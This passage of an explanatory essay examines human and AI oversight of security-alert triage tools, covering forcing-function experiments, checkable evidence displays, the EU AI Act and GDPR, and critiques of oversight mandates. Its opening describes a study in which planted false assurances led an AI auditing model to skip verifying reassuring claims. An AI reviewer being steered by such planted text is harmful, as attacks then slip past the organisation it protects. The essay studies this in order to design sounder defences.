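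The DeepSeek model could have caught most of the false assurances. While auditing, it disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances. Most of the gap during the audit came from the model not checking the reassuring claims.

Simple remedies mostly failed. Rewording the assurances as claims the model still had to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions. On new functions, the gain was less than half as large and could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code next to the note didn't help. The most reliable method was to check the claims in a separate step and then show the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. In a test the researchers had specified in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's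 accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance.

For a SOC, this suggests giving the second reviewer the logs without the first tool's summary. If the reviewer must see the summary, a separate step should check each claim in it, such as "the accountant had booked a flight". Buying the second model from a different company isn't enough, because the researchers found the same tendency in models from four vendors. Testing a model once isn't enough either, because one Alibaba model seemed immune to false assurances on the first set of functions but lost 11 points on a later set.

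The study may understate the difficulty in a SOC. Its models had all the relevant code, whereas checking a claim about the accountant's travel may require searching another system. If the second reviewer can't search that system, it can only repeat the claim or report that it can't verify it.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

A SOC can also hide the verdict routinely, and not only as a test, until the analyst has recorded a decision. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

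Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making an initial decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
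| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those without AI. The steps didn't improve results overall, perhaps because they also made people a little less likely to accept good suggestions. Results didn't differ significantly among the three steps, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

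Users rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among the half of participants who most enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from the forcing steps. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A SOC that chooses the interface its analysts prefer could therefore pick the one they perform worst with when the AI is wrong.

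The later evidence comes from related designs rather than repeats of this experiment. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

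Forming an opinion first doesn't remove the influence of the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their initial assessments towards the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as the expert, but harmful when the adviser is wrong. A SOC can at least record an analyst's decisions before and after seeing the tool's verdict, so that a colleague could review any alert the analyst first chose to escalate and then closed.

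Having analysts record a first decision on every alert would probably make them miss more attacks than it helps them catch. Suppose it adds one minute to each five-minute reading. Analysts can then read 83 alerts a day instead of 100. If the 17 they drop contain half an attack on average, the SOC misses one more attack every two days. Deciding first helps only with attacks that the tool wrongly labels benign. If that happens to 5% of the eight attacks analysts see each day, and deciding first closes the whole 29-point gap found in Bono's trial, the SOC catches one more attack about every nine days.

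The balance is better if analysts decide before seeing the tool's verdict only for the ten alerts a day that affect payroll, administrators' accounts and similar targets, which takes about as much time as two readings. The software should pick these alerts by the account affected, because if it picked them by verdict, analysts could infer the verdict from being asked to decide first. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

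### Evidence that takes seconds to check

Showing more evidence doesn't help if people don't check it. The explanations in the meal experiment listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so comparing the list with the photograph would have exposed the mistake. Yet only 8% of the people who were immediately shown the explanation chose the right ingredient.

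Gaps are hard to notice, so a tool should display them. For the accountant's login, it could replace the paragraph about a business trip with a list of questions.

| Question | What the tool found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Was the accountant travelling? | A flight booking for the previous day | Link to the booking |
| Did the login come from a company laptop? | No | Link to the log entry |
| Has the account changed any mail settings since? | Not searched | None |

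An analyst can read this in a few seconds. The last line shows that the tool never checked for the rule forwarding the accountant's mail, a fact the paragraph would have left out. Analysts should write the list of questions for each type of alert in advance, because a tool that chose its own questions could list only those with reassuring answers.

Making evidence easy to check has some support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone. At the university SOC, analysts hardly used their AI companion until it supplied screenshots of its sources. This shows that they wanted evidence, but not that it helped them catch more mistakes.

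A link to a source also makes a claim look well supported even if nobody opens it, and it may lead to a real log entry from the wrong hour. The SOC can test whether analysts check the sources by planting a few alerts in which the linked source contradicts the tool's answer and counting how many analysts notice.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (which the Act calls "automation bias"), interpret that output, and disregard or reverse it.

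The article doesn't require anyone to show what share of mistakes overseers catch. It also suits visible recommendations better than filtering, because overseers can't reverse the tool's decision on an alert they never saw. The duty to watch for malfunctions could arguably include reading a sample of the alerts the filter drops.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, partly because the technical standards are late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain ones in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk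 systems.

A system already on the market by the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A vendor and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether new ranking weights in a covered tool count as a significant change.

Most SOC tools will fall outside Article 14. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. (A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it.) So a tool that searches a water company's logs for stolen passwords would not be high-risk on that ground. It could still be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines.

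Tools that watch employees are less clearly excluded from the high-risk category. Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and recital 55 deals only with safety components. Software that scores staff for signs of insider theft and reports them to their managers might therefore be high-risk, though it isn't settled how far security monitoring counts as evaluating workers.

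Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, but a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation isn't preparatory. A tool that collects an employee's login records for an investigator might therefore qualify, but not if it labels the employee a likely thief. Splitting the tool into separate modules wouldn't help a vendor qualify, because the guidelines treat connected systems as one, according to another law firm, Gowling WLG.

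These guidelines are a draft. The Commission planned to finalise them by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The European Commission (2026) states that they aren't binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 4 of the Act, as amended in 2026, does cover ordinary SOC tools. It requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Training may help, but studies of medical diagnosis cited by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that steps taken at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching people about their biases.

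An older law may matter more to the accountant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a credit score that the German company SCHUFA had supplied to a bank, which then refused a loan (case C-634/21). SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

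This ruling comes close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, because under it what determines the outcome matters as well as who signs it. The ruling applies only to scores about people, so it wouldn't normally cover the ranking of alerts about servers. Locking the accountant out for a morning probably isn't a significant enough effect for the ruling to apply, but dismissing the accountant because of an insider-risk score probably would be.

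Whether an employer draws strongly on a score is partly an empirical question. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. But as the Wisconsin bail study showed, a high rate of agreement between decisions and scores isn't enough to prove strong reliance. An employer could measure the score's effect by randomly hiding it in some cases.

### Does requiring human oversight help?

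Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then let an agency adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person checks its output, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using a tool, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it.

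A SOC meets the same problem when it asks a vendor about missed attacks and the vendor replies that analysts make the final decision. That is untrue for alerts the tool closes and only partly reassuring for the rest, given how often a wrong "benign" label misled the analysts in Bono's trial.

The main argument against limiting the tool's influence is that people do worse without it. Bono's analysts found far fewer malicious emails per minute without the tool, and participants in the meal experiment also did worse without AI. These results support using the tool, but they provide little evidence about the value of having a person check its output. The simulated AI in the meal experiment would have scored 75% on its own, so on average the people overseeing it made the result worse. These findings are compatible with Green's view, which doesn't depend on people doing better alone.

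Human checks still have some value, since just over half of Bono's analysts caught the attack despite the wrong label. That value also depends on who does the checking. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes research in which experts tend to discount good AI advice, while novices tend to follow bad advice. Senior analysts may therefore need to see the tool's record of correct calls, while new analysts may need to see its record of errors.

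Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet in a SOC than in most government offices, because a SOC can plant test attacks and measure how many its analysts catch. It could require this measurement before counting an analyst's approval as a safeguard. If the catch rate is low because analysts have five minutes per alert and see only a summary, the managers who set those conditions should share responsibility for what the analysts miss.
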